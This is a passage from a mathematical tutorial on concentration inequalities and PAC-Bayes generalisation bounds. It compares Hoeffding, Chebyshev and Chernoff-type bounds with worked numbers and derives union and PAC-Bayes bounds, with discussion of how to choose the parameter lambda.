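where ℓ is the loss on one example. With probability at least 1 − δ, M is at most r + ln(1/δ)/λ. What remains is to relate M to R, and Hoeffding's lemma does so by R ≤ M + λ/(8n).

Other inequalities can take the lemma's place. For losses that are never negative, van Erven proves that R ≤ M + (λ/(2n))·E[ℓ²]. If the loss also lies in [0, 1], then ℓ² is at most ℓ, so E[ℓ²] is at most R, and rearranging gives

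R·(1 − λ/(2n)) ≤ r + ln(1/δ)/λ

whenever λ is below 2n. This is much better than Hoeffding's inequality when the risk is small. Take a single fixed classifier that makes 10 mistakes on 1,000 examples. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its risk by 0.049. The variant with λ = 500 gives 0.021.

The variant is an improvement, but its best λ depends on r, so a user can no longer work it out before seeing the data, even for one fixed predictor. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem only because its moment bound is the same at every level of risk.

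### Why an exponential and not a square

Applying Markov's inequality to the squared deviation of a variable from its mean gives Chebyshev's inequality. The probability of a deviation of s or more, in either direction, is at most the variance divided by s². A loss in [0, 1] has variance at most 1/4, so the average of n independent losses has variance at most 1/(4n), and with probability at least 1 − δ

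|R − r| ≤ 1/(2√(nδ)).

Both margins shrink like 1/√n, but Chebyshev's contains the factor 1/√δ where Hoeffding's has √(2·ln(1/δ)). The next table gives the margins for n = 1,000. Its last column shows the normal approximation for a classifier that guesses by coin toss, which is close to that classifier's true margin.

| δ | Chebyshev | Hoeffding | Coin toss, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
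| 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 0.158 | 0.048 | 0.037 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 15.8 | 0.083 | 0.075 |

Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million roughly doubles Hoeffding's margin but multiplies Chebyshev's by more than 200, taking it far above 1, the largest possible loss. Part of the difference at δ = 0.05 arises because Chebyshev's inequality covers deviations in both directions, but the one-sided version, Cantelli's inequality, only lowers the margin from 0.071 to 0.069.

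For a margin of 0.01 at δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 examples and Chebyshev's requires 50,000. At δ = 10⁻⁶, they require about 69,000 and 2.5 billion. Values of δ this small are common in learning theory, because a union bound over many predictors gives each one only a small share of the total failure probability.

Chebyshev's inequality is weak because it uses only the mean and variance. Sutherland describes a variable for which it is exact. The variable is 0 with probability 1 − δ, and 1/√δ or −1/√δ with probability δ/2 each. Its variance is 1, yet it lands 1/√δ from its mean with probability δ. Someone who knows only the variance cannot rule this out. Averages of many independent bounded losses do not behave this way, and the exponential moment reflects this difference because it depends on every moment of the variable. The parameter λ sets how much weight the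 high moments get, and the best λ rises from 155 to 332 as δ falls from 0.05 to 10⁻⁶.

Chebyshev's inequality is still useful when the losses are uncorrelated but not independent. It can also give a smaller margin than Hoeffding's inequality when the user knows that the variance is small. For a risk of 0.01 under the 0-1 loss, the variance is 0.0099, and at δ = 0.05 Chebyshev's margin is 0.014, compared with Hoeffding's 0.039. This comparison favours Chebyshev's inequality because Hoeffding's does not use the variance. With the same information, applied through Hertz's version of the lemma, the exponential method gives a margin of 0.008.

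### What the Markov step loses

For the coin-toss classifier at δ = 0.05, the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.026, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.039. Since margins shrink like 1/√n, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.2 times as many examples to give the same margin. The actual probability that the gap reaches 0.039 is only about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the 5% the bound allows.

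The lemma contributes almost none of this loss. At the best λ, its bound on the exponential moment is 1/δ = 20, and the true moment for the coin is 19.94. The threshold in Markov's inequality is exp(λs) = 1/δ² = 400, so the tail bound is 20/400, which is the 5%.

The moment of 20 is the sum of three parts, and the first two make Markov's inequality loose. About 10 comes from samples in which the gap stays below 0.039 and the bad event does not happen. About 7 comes from the amount by which the exponential exceeds 400 when the bad event does happen. The remaining 3 or so is 400 times the true probability of the bad event. Markov's inequality would be exact if the first two parts were zero, but the exponential is positive below the threshold and keeps growing above it.

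Freedman points out that the bound is exact if f jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold x, since E[f(Z)]/f(x) is then the tail probability itself. This doesn't help in practice, because the expectation is as hard to find as the probability. The exponential is a smooth replacement for the jump, and the slack in the bound measures how closely the exponential fits it.

As δ shrinks, the bound's relative error grows when measured on the probability but shrinks when measured on the margin. When δ is 10⁻⁶, the normal approximation gives a true probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁸, so the bound on the probability is too large by a factor of about 14. *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities* (2022) calls this a major drawback of the Chernoff bound, because the bound has the right exponential rate but no constant limits its ratio to the true tail. The margin is only 11% too wide at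 δ = 10⁻⁶, compared with 49% at δ = 0.05. A certificate reports a margin, so the growing ratio is harmless for most users of generalisation bounds.

### The missing factor

The shape of the normal distribution explains the growing ratio. The chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a large number z is approximately

exp(−z²/2)/(z·√(2π)).

For a standard normal variable, the Chernoff method gives the tail bound exp(−z²/2), which lacks the factor 1/(z·√(2π)) found in the large-z approximation of the tail. The average of many coin tosses is close to normal by the central limit theorem, so a sharp version of Hoeffding's inequality would probably include a similar factor.

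Talagrand (1995) supplied the missing factor in *The missing factor in Hoeffding's inequalities*. He started from the sharper form of Hoeffding's bound, which depends on the mean. For a sum of n losses whose binomial counterpart has standard deviation σ, his result multiplies Hoeffding's bound for a deviation of x by a constant times σ/(σ + x) + 1/σ, over a limited range of x. He proved that the constant exists but did not give its value, so nobody can compute a certificate from the theorem. *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method* (2015) aims to supply missing factors with explicit constants.

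Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, shows that Hoeffding's sharper bounds are the best possible among those that are products with one factor per variable. Hoeffding's proof is exact after it replaces the step function with an exponential, so a better bound requires a different replacement. Bentkus therefore follows Eaton and Pinelis in using functions that are zero up to some point below the threshold and then grow like a power. These functions are zero on most of the samples in which the sum stays below the threshold.

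Bentkus's theorem compares any sum of independent variables in [0, 1] with a binomial variable that has the same mean. At whole numbers, the tail of the sum is at most e ≈ 2.72 times the binomial tail. For any loss in [0, 1] with risk 1/2 and n = 1,000, the gap therefore reaches 0.039 with probability at most 0.020, compared with 0.048 from Hoeffding's inequality. The comparison holds throughout the tail, so the error no longer grows without limit as δ shrinks. The theorem also covers sums in which each term may depend on earlier ones, and for this wider class the constant must be at least 2.

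With the 0-1 loss and one fixed classifier, none of these inequalities is needed, because the number of mistakes has a binomial distribution. A computer can find the largest risk at which 260 or fewer mistakes still have probability 0.05. This gives a bound of 0.284, compared with 0.299 from Hoeffding's inequality, so the binomial calculation is the better choice for a single classifier and a clean test set.

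### Powers against exponentials

Even within Markov's inequality, the exponential is not the best choice. In 1995 Thomas Philips and Randolph Nelson proved that the best bound from a power of the variable is never worse than Chernoff's. The proof, which Freedman extends to a wider class of functions, is short. Let m_k be the average of Zᵏ over the cases in which Z is positive, counting the other cases as zero. Markov's inequality gives P(Z ≥ x) ≤ m_k/xᵏ for every k. Expanding both exponentials in their series, and dropping the cases in which Z is not positive, gives

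E[exp(λZ)]/exp(λx) ≥ (m₀ + λm₁ + λ²m₂/2 + …)/(1 + λx + λ²x²/2 + …).

The ratio of the k-th terms is m_k/xᵏ. A ratio of two sums of positive terms is at least the smallest of the term-by-term ratios, so some power gives a tail bound at least as tight as the exponential's, whatever λ is.

The statement is also a textbook exercise. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark built on a textbook about randomised algorithms, includes an answer by Google's Gemini model. Gemini writes Chernoff's bound as a weighted average of the power bounds, so the smallest power bound cannot exceed it. The weights are those of a Poisson distribution with mean λx. In the coin-toss example that mean is about 6, and the sixth power gives the best bound. It bounds the probability of a gap of 0.039 by 0.035, compared with 0.05 from the exponential and a true value of about 0.007.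 Choosing the best power for δ = 0.05 narrows the margin from 0.039 to 0.036.

That is a small gain for a lot of extra work. For independent terms, the exponential moment of a sum splits into factors, but power moments do not. For n independent copies of a centred variable with moments μ₂, μ₃, μ₄ and μ₆, the sixth moment of the sum is

nμ₆ + 15n(n − 1)μ₄μ₂ + 10n(n − 1)μ₃² + 15n(n − 1)(n − 2)μ₂³,

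and each further power brings more cross terms. The user would also have to search over whole numbers k, whereas simple calculus finds the best λ. PAC-Bayes bounds have one more reason to keep the exponential, since the change-of-measure inequality works with the logarithm of an exponential moment.

### Who found the method

The Chernoff method, which applies Markov's inequality to an exponential, predates its name. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) traces it to work by Sergei Bernstein in 1924.

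Harald Cramér came to exponential moments from insurance. An insurer's total payout is a sum of many claims. The central limit theorem describes the ordinary fluctuations of this sum, but not the rare totals that could ruin the company. Cramér's *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (published in French in 1938 and in Hugo Touchette's English translation in 2018) deals with deviations that grow in proportion to n. If the exponential moment is finite for multipliers near zero, the probability of such deviations falls exponentially in n, at a rate that Cramér identified. His main tool was the exponential tilting used above in the second proof of Hoeffding's lemma. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, but a certificate requires an inequality that holds at the user's actual n.

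Herman Chernoff came to the subject while visiting Stanford in 1951, unaware of Cramér's work. He wanted to measure how efficiently a test separates two hypotheses, and derived the exponential rate by a long argument. He recalled in Bather's *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff* (1996) that his colleague Herman Rubin said part of the result could be proved much more easily and, when Chernoff doubted it, showed him the short proof using Markov's inequality. Chernoff thanked Rubin in a technical report but not in the published paper of 1952, because the argument seemed too trivial to mention. He later regretted this and said that the bound "is certainly Rubin's". The Stanford Department of Statistics' *Remembering Herman Chernoff (1923–2026)* dates the bound to 1952 and notes that it became a standard tool in computer science and electrical engineering, well beyond its original purpose.

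Cramér and Chernoff worked with the exponential moment of a given variable. In *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963), Hoeffding removed the need to know the distribution. His best-known bound requires only the endpoints of the variable's range, which for the 0-1 loss are known without looking at any data.

The loose use of names extends to the Markov step, which Alquier calls the "Chernoff bound" and van Erven the Cramér–Chernoff method.

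## From one fixed predictor to any predictor learned from the data

In the running example, Hoeffding's inequality bounds a classifier's risk by 0.299 if the user chose that classifier before drawing the sample. This guarantee does not cover the best of 100 classifiers, because the user picks it using the sample. Suppose again that all 100 guess by independent coin tosses. The gap of any one of them exceeds the margin of 0.039 on only about 0.7% of samples. But on roughly half of all samples, at least one of the 100 gaps exceeds the margin, and then so does the gap of the classifier with the fewest mistakes. The fixed-predictor bound, which is meant to fail at most 5% of the time, therefore fails about half the time when applied to that classifier.

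The proof breaks where it factorises the exponential moment, because the losses of a predictor chosen from the sample are no longer independent.

### A union bound over the predictors

A bound that holds for all M candidates at once also covers the candidate the user picks, however they pick it. The union bound provides one, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. To prove this, let N be the number of events that occur. The indicator of "at least one occurs" is never larger than N, and the expectation of N is the sum of the probabilities. The events need not be independent, which matters here because all the classifiers are evaluated on the same examples.

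Let each predictor's bound fail with probability at most δ/M. The failures then add up to at most δ, and Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)) for all M predictors at once.

In the running example, each classifier's share is 0.05/100 = 0.0005, and ln(M/δ) = ln 2,000 = 7.60. The margin is 0.062, so the best classifier's risk is at most 0.26 + 0.062 = 0.322. With the same share, the exact binomial calculation gives a bound of 0.308. Chebyshev's inequality would give a margin of 0.707.

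The bound depends on M only through ln M, so adding candidates increases the margin slowly. A class of a million classifiers would raise the margin from 0.062 to 0.092, and doubling the original margin would take about 800 billion classifiers. Alquier attributes the ln M term to the need to learn which of the M predictors is best. The bound is informative only while ln M is small compared with n.

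For 100 independent events of probability 0.0005, the chance that at least one occurs is 4.9%, so the union bound of 5% is almost exact. The bound is loose when the events overlap heavily. If the 100 classifiers were identical, they would all fail on the same samples and no correction would be needed, yet the formula would still add ln 100. Van Erven calls the union bound "quite crude" for predictors with very similar losses.

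The shares need not be equal. With any weights π(h) that sum to one, fixed before the sample, the bound for h can fail with probability at most π(h)·δ. For a fixed λ, the linear form of Hoeffding's inequality then becomes

R(h) ≤ r(h) + λ/(8n) + (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ))/λ for all h at once.

Suppose the user gives a favourite classifier weight ½ and divides the other half equally among the remaining 99. At λ = 247, the margin is 0.046 for the favourite and 0.064 for each of the others, compared with 0.062 under equal weights. If the learned classifier is not the favourite, its margin is therefore less than 0.003 larger than under equal weights.

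The formula also works for infinitely many predictors if they can be listed one by one. It fails for a neural network with real-valued weights, because a continuous prior gives each setting of the weights probability zero, which makes ln(1/π(h)) infinite. Covering that case requires averaging over predictors before bounding any probability.

### The general bound, step by step

We fix λ and the prior π before drawing the sample. We write E_S for an average over samples, E_π for an average over predictors drawn from the prior, and E_ρ for an average over predictors drawn from the posterior ρ.

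**Moment.** By Hoeffding's lemma, every fixed predictor h satisfies

E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − r(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

The proof uses the bounded loss and the independent examples here and nowhere else.

**Average over the prior.** The right-hand side is the same for every h, so it also bounds the prior average:

E_π E_S[exp(λ(R − r))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

**Swap.** Imagine a table with a row for each predictor and a column for each sample. The last inequality averages each row first and then combines the rows. Averaging each column first gives the same total, so

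E_S E_π[exp(λ(R − r))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

Fubini's theorem extends this to infinite tables, because the exponential is positive and the prior gives the rows the same weights in every column. The inner average, denoted W, is one positive number per sample. The user cannot compute W because it depends on the unknown risks, but its mean is at most exp(λ²/(8n)).

**Change of measure.** The next step relates W, an average under the prior, to averages under every possible posterior. It uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which holds for any bounded function g of the predictor:

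ln E_π[exp(g)] = max over ρ of { E_ρ[g] − KL(ρ‖π) }.

Alquier notes that Solomon Kullback already knew the finite case, and that Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved the general one.

For the proof, tilt the prior by g, as the second proof of Hoeffding's lemma tilted the distribution of a loss:

π_g(h) = π(h)·exp(g(h)) / E_π[exp(g)].

Taking the logarithm of ρ(h)/π_g(h) and averaging under ρ gives

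KL(ρ‖π_g) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ[g] + ln E_π[exp(g)].

The left-hand side is never negative. Since ln x ≤ x − 1, the ρ-average of ln(π_g/ρ), which equals −KL(ρ‖π_g), is at most the ρ-average of π_g/ρ − 1, and that is at most zero. Hence E_ρ[g] − KL(ρ‖π) never exceeds ln E_π[exp(g)], with equality when ρ = π_g.

With the earlier prior π of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on predictors A, B and C, and with g equal to 2 for B and 0 for the others, ln E_π[exp(g)] is 0.954. E_ρ[g] − KL(ρ‖π) is 0.5 if ρ keeps the prior weights, 0.614 if it puts all the weight on B, and 0.922 if its weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. It reaches 0.954 when ρ is the tilted prior, with weights of about 0.19, 0.71 and 0.10.

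With g = λ(R − r), the formula gives, on every sample and for every posterior,

λ·E_ρ[R − r] − KL(ρ‖π) ≤ ln W.

**Markov's inequality.** With probability at least 1 − δ, W is at most exp(λ²/(8n))/δ. Taking logarithms, combining this with the previous line and dividing by λ gives

E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ, for all ρ at once.

This is the fixed-λ PAC-Bayes bound, which Alquier credits essentially to a preprint by Olivier Catoni. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) dates Catoni's result to 2003 and derives it as a special case of a more general theorem, again using Hoeffding's lemma to bound the exponential moment.

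W does not depend on the posterior ρ, so the proof applies Markov's inequality only once, to W. On every sample where W is small, the bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously.

If ρ puts all its weight on one predictor h, KL(ρ‖π) is ln(1/π(h)), and the result is exactly the weighted union bound. Van Erven therefore calls PAC-Bayes a "continuous union bound". The general form also removes the unnecessary penalty when there are 100 identical classifiers. A posterior that spreads its weight equally over the copies has zero KL divergence from the uniform prior, so at λ = 247 the margin falls from 0.062 to 0.043.

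### A prior tuned on the same sample

Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, locate the step that needs a data-free prior. Suppose the prior depends on the sample, and call it π_S. The change of measure and Markov's inequality still work, and with probability at least 1 − δ they give, for the posterior that an algorithm produces,

λ·E_ρ[R − r] ≤ KL(ρ‖π_S) + ln(ξ/δ), where ξ = E_S E_{π_S}[exp(λ(R − r))].

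The difficult step is bounding ξ. Hoeffding's lemma bounds only the row averages in the table of predictors and samples. The row weights now change from column to column, so the total is no longer a weighted average of those row averages.

The 100 coin-tossing classifiers show how large the error can be. If the "prior" and the posterior both put all their weight on the classifier with the fewest mistakes, the KL divergence is zero. At λ = 155, the fixed-λ formula then gives a margin of 0.039, which fails on about half of all samples. The formula assumes that ξ is at most 20, but ξ is actually above 400.

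A prior can still use data if the proof accounts for it. The simplest way is to split the sample, choosing the prior on one part and computing the bound on the other. With 1,000 examples split equally, the user can choose the best of the 100 classifiers on the first half and certify it on the second, with a margin of √(ln(20)/1,000) = 0.055. The union bound on all 1,000 examples gives a larger margin of 0.062. An equal split gives the smaller margin whenever M is larger than 1/δ. However, selecting on only 500 examples may produce a worse classifier, which comparing the margins doesn't take into account.

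*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) uses a cross-bounding scheme for combinations of classifiers. The scheme keeps the classifiers and the prior independent of the data used to compute their bound, so users can learn the classifiers as well as their voting weights.

Another way is to limit how strongly the prior reacts to the data. Rivasplata and colleagues generalise a result by Dziugaite and Roy for priors that satisfy ε-differential privacy, a condition under which replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε). The user can then tune the prior on the whole sample, for a surcharge on the KL divergence of

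ln 2 + nε²/2 + ε·√((n/2)·ln(4/δ)).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the extra term for privacy is about 1.2 for ε = 0.01 and about 10.4 for ε = 0.1. Choosing freely among 100 classifiers adds only ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so privacy helps only if the prior hardly depends on any single example, or if the class is much larger.

### Three guarantees from one exponential moment

The fixed-λ bound limits the average risk under ρ, but a user who deploys a single predictor drawn from ρ may want to know the risk of that predictor. If the average risk is 0.1, for example, the draw could have a 90% chance of giving a perfect predictor and a 10% chance of giving one that is always wrong.

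The swapped inequality also yields a bound for the single draw. Replacing the prior average by a posterior average, with each predictor reweighted by π(h)/ρ(h), gives

E_S E_ρ[exp(λ(R(h) − r(h)) − ln(ρ(h)/π(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

Markov's inequality now applies to the sample and the draw together. With probability at least 1 − δ over both,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + λ/(8n) + (ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The bound now uses the log-ratio of the drawn predictor instead of the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence. With the prior 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and the posterior 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 from the example, the log-ratio is −1.61 for A, 1.16 for B and −0.92 for C, and its posterior average is 0.678. Drawing a predictor that is less likely under the posterior than under the prior therefore reduces the bound's complexity term, though that predictor's empirical risk will usually be higher.

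Researchers call such results single-draw or disintegrated bounds. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) traces them to Blanchard and Fleuret and to Catoni, both in 2007, and points out their main restriction, which is that they cover only the posterior that a specified algorithm produces from the sample. The fixed-λ bound, by contrast, covers all posteriors at once. For example, a user who draws ten predictors from ρ and keeps the one with the lowest empirical risk is no longer drawing from ρ. The new distribution gives any predictor at most ten times its weight under ρ, so adding ln 10 to the log-ratio makes the bound valid again, which raises it by 0.009 at λ = 247.

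Finally, Jensen's inequality can take the place of Markov's. It implies that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so E_S[ln W] ≤ ln E_S[W] ≤ λ²/(8n). Averaging the change-of-measure inequality over samples then gives

E_S E_ρ R ≤ E_S[E_ρ r + KL(ρ‖π)/λ] + λ/(8n).

| Guarantee | What it bounds | Complexity and confidence terms, divided by λ | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
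| Posterior average | Average risk under ρ, for every ρ at once | KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) | δ, over samples |
| Single draw | Risk of one predictor drawn from a specified algorithm's ρ | ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) + ln(1/δ) | δ, over samples and draws |
| In expectation | Risk averaged over samples and draws | Average of KL(ρ‖π) over samples | Not applicable |

The bound in expectation contains no δ because it describes an algorithm's long-run average. It doesn't guarantee anything about a particular training run, so it could hold even if the algorithm failed badly on a few samples and did well on the rest. Alquier recalls that the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov suggested calling such results EAC-Bayes, for "expectedly approximately correct". *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) ranks bounds in expectation as weaker than PAC-Bayes bounds, and single-draw bounds as stronger.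 Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, note that the distinction between an average and a single draw matters only for randomised algorithms, since a deterministic one returns the same predictor from the same sample.

That ranking concerns how specific the promise is. A user who wants to compare many posteriors on one sample still needs the posterior-average form.

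λ is easier to choose in the bound in expectation, because the average KL divergence K is a fixed number for a given algorithm and prior. The choice λ = √(8nK) therefore does not depend on the sample, and it bounds the expected gap by √(K/(2n)). For the best of 100 classifiers under a uniform prior, K is ln 100 and the bound is 0.048. With coin-tossing classifiers the true expected gap is about 0.040, so the bound is only about a fifth too large. Van Erven explains that K is smallest when the prior is the average of the posterior over all samples. K is then the mutual information between the sample and the predictor, which measures how much the predictor reveals about the data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues credit Xu and Raginsky with starting the current interest in such bounds.

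Many users combine the predictors instead of drawing one. For a convex loss, such as the squared error, Alquier uses Jensen's inequality to show that the averaged predictor's risk is at most the average risk under ρ, so the fixed-λ bound covers it too. This argument doesn't apply to the 0-1 loss, which is not convex. In a two-class problem, a weighted majority vote is wrong only where predictors with at least half of the posterior weight are wrong, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most twice the average risk. An average risk of 0.322 would therefore give a bound of 0.644 on the vote's risk, which is worse than the 0.5 risk of a coin toss. The vote's actual risk is often much lower than this bound because different predictors make different mistakes, but proving this requires information about how their mistakes overlap.

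### The Gibbs posterior and the two roles of λ

Once λ is fixed, only E_ρ r + KL(ρ‖π)/λ in the bound depends on the posterior. The Donsker–Varadhan formula with g = −λr identifies the posterior that minimises it:

ρ_λ(h) = π(h)·exp(−λr(h)) / E_π[exp(−λr)].

This is the Gibbs posterior. The name comes from statistical physics, where weights of this form give the probability of each state of a system and λ corresponds to the inverse temperature. The minimum value is −(1/λ)·ln E_π[exp(−λr)]. The proof of the bound also uses a tilted prior, with g = λ(R − r), but that prior depends on the unknown risks and is needed only for the proof. The Gibbs posterior depends only on empirical risks, so a user can compute it, at least for a finite class.

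For M predictors with equal prior weights, a posterior concentrated on the predictor with the lowest empirical risk has KL divergence ln M. Its margin is λ/(8n) + ln(M/δ)/λ. The two terms are equal, and their sum smallest, at

λ = √(8n·ln(M/δ)).

The margin is then √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)), as in the union bound over predictors. This λ depends only on n, M and δ, so the user can fix it in advance. In the running example, λ is about 247. The Gibbs posterior's bound is no higher, so its average risk is also at most 0.322.

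Alquier's tutorial prints this λ with the logarithm in the denominator, as √(8n/ln(M/δ)), which would be about 32. The tutorial's final bound is correct, but using the misprinted value would give a margin of 0.238 for the best classifier and a risk bound of 0.498.

Using 32 would also change the Gibbs posterior. Suppose the best classifier made 260 mistakes and the other 99 made 300 each.

| λ | Gibbs weight on the best classifier | Average empirical risk | Bound on average risk |
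|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.6% | 0.299 | 0.396 |
| 247 | 99.5% | 0.260 | 0.322 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 0.260 | 0.393 |

The posterior is still very close to the prior at λ = 32. It concentrates on the best classifier at λ = 1,000, but the term λ/(8n) alone then adds 0.125 to the certificate.

λ controls how much weight the Gibbs posterior gives to low empirical risk during training, and it also balances the two parts of the margin in the bound. Alquier points out that λ has only the second role for a user who picks the predictor with the fewest mistakes, so a poor λ loosens the bound but leaves the predictor unchanged. With the Gibbs posterior, a poor λ worsens both. Alquier also warns that if the bound is loose, choosing λ to minimise it will probably not give good predictions.

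The λ used for training can differ from the λ used in the bound. The bound at λ = 247 holds for every posterior, including the Gibbs posterior trained with λ = 1,000, and limits that posterior's average risk to 0.322. The user can even tune the training value on the sample, but must fix the bound's value before seeing the sample. The union bound over a grid will relax this requirement.

The Gibbs posterior can also serve as its own prior, which makes the KL divergence zero. Rivasplata and colleagues bound the exponential moment for this data-dependent prior by showing that the Gibbs distribution changes little when one example changes. Their bound on the gap has no term that grows with the size of the class, but its constants are large. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a training value of 247, the margin is 1.18, so the bound is vacuous.

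### Large and continuous classes

Alquier's second numerical example is a small neural network that sorts greyscale images of 100 × 100 pixels into two classes. It has 100 hidden units, and each of its 100 × 10,001 = 1,000,100 weights is either −1 or +1, so there are 2 to the power 1,000,100 possible networks. The training sample has 10,000 images, and at least one of these networks classifies all of them correctly.

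Each binary weight adds ln 2 = 0.69 to ln M, so ln(M/δ) is about 693,219 at δ = 0.05. The risk bound is

√(693,219/20,000) = 5.89.

The tutorial prints 13.58, which does not follow from its own formula, although both values are vacuous. It adds that the bound would still be vacuous with a million images. For a million images, the formula gives 0.59, which is below 1 but worse than guessing between the two classes. The bound needs about 1.4 million images to fall below 0.5 and about 35 million to reach 0.1.

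These figures come from a uniform prior and a posterior concentrated on one network, the combination with the largest penalty, so they do not show that the network generalises badly. The non-vacuous bounds researchers have since computed for neural networks use posteriors much closer to their priors.

For real-valued weights, a common choice is a normal distribution for both prior and posterior. Let the prior have mean zero and standard deviation σ for each of d weights, and let the posterior have mean m and standard deviation s. Then

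KL(ρ‖π) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·[s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1],

where ‖m‖ is the length of the vector m. The first term measures how far the learned weights have moved from zero, and the second measures how precisely the posterior specifies them. Alquier assumes that the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance between weight vectors. Averaging over the posterior instead of using m itself then raises the empirical risk by at most L·s·√d. A smaller s reduces this cost but increases the KL divergence.

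With d = 10, n = 1,000, σ = 1 and Alquier's choice of s = σ/√n, a learned m of length 3 gives a KL divergence of 4.5 + 29.5 = 34.0. The 4.5 comes from the length of m, and the 29.5 from s being much smaller than σ. At the best λ, about 544, the margin is 0.136, and the averaging adds at most 0.1·L to the empirical risk at m.

With the normal family, the user can minimise the bound over m and s alone, which is usually easier than computing the Gibbs posterior. Statisticians call the result a variational approximation of that posterior. But the best λ now depends on ‖m‖, which the user learns from the sample. Alquier avoids this problem by considering only vectors m shorter than a limit set in advance. With a limit of 3, the user can fix λ = 544 before seeing the data. If the best weight vector is longer than 3, the bound at λ = 544 still holds for it, but is looser than at the λ that suits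 its length.

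## Choosing the penalty parameter: the union bound over a finite grid

The fixed-λ bound adds a margin of λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ to the empirical risk. This margin is smallest at

λ = √(8n·(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))).

The user knows n and δ before drawing the sample, but not the KL divergence, because the posterior is learned from the sample. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the best λ is about 167 for a posterior with a KL divergence of 0.5 and about 2,006 for one with a KL divergence of 500. Using either value for the other posterior makes the bound much looser.

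| KL divergence | Margin at λ = 167 | Margin at λ = 2,006 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.252 |
| 500 | 3.03 | 0.50 |

Two default choices, λ = n and λ = √n, need no knowledge of the KL divergence. In the running example they give margins of 0.133 and 0.244, compared with 0.062 at the best λ. With λ = n, the term λ/(8n) stays at 1/8 however large the sample is. With λ = √n, the margin shrinks like 1/√n, but it grows linearly with the KL divergence rather than with its square root.

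### Why the user cannot optimise λ afterwards

It is tempting to learn the posterior first, compute its KL divergence, and then insert the best λ. To see where the proof breaks, take a single fixed predictor and write Δ for its gap. Hoeffding's lemma gives, for each λ fixed in advance,

E_S[exp(λΔ − λ²/(8n))] ≤ 1.

A user who picks λ after seeing the sample may pick a different λ for each sample, so the proof would have to bound the expected maximum of exp(λΔ − λ²/(8n)) over all λ. When the gap Δ is positive, this maximum is exp(2nΔ²), reached at λ = 4nΔ.

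For a classifier that guesses by coin toss, Δ is approximately normal with mean zero and variance 1/(4n), so 2nΔ² is approximately Z²/2 for a standard normal variable Z. The density of Z is proportional to exp(−z²/2). Multiplying it by exp(z²/2) leaves a positive constant, whose integral over the real line is infinite. The mean of exp(Z²/2) is therefore infinite, so Markov's inequality gives no useful bound on it.

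The real gap of a coin-tossing classifier cannot exceed ½, so the true expectation is finite. If samples with a negative gap count as 1, the expectation is about 4.3 for n = 1,000 and about 22 for n = 1,000,000, and it grows like the fourth root of n. The original proof's bound of 1 at this point no longer holds.

A broken proof does not make every formula that comes out of it false. Suppose the posterior puts all its weight on one predictor h from a list. Before drawing the sample, the user can give each predictor its own penalty parameter, λ_h = √(8n·ln(1/(π(h)δ))), and let its bound fail with probability at most π(h)·δ. The weighted union bound over predictors then gives

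R(h) ≤ r(h) + √((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) for all h at once,

which is the fixed-λ bound with the best λ inserted. The user picks λ_h by picking h, but every λ_h was on the list beforehand. With the favourite classifier from the earlier example, which has prior weight ½, this lowers the margin from 0.046 to 0.043. For a posterior that spreads its weight over several predictors, the argument is not available, since there is a continuum of such posteriors and no list to prepare.

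According to *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024), Hellström and Durisi (2020) and Guedj and Pujol (2021) both made this mistake while trying to extend a well-known PAC-Bayes bound by David McAllester from bounded to sub-Gaussian losses. Both derived an intermediate bound in which λ had to be fixed before the data were drawn, then optimised λ without accounting for the choice. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call this a small mistake and credit Remark 14 of Banerjee and Montúfar's *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) with pointing it out. Applying a union bound directly would not fix it, because the optimal λ depends on the sample and can take infinitely many values.

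Hellström and Durisi corrected their result in 2021 using properties specific to sub-Gaussian variables. One is that the infinite expectation becomes finite when the exponent is scaled down slightly. In the normal approximation, exp(c·2nΔ²) has mean 1/√(1 − c) for any c between 0 and 1, so c = 0.99 gives a mean of 10.

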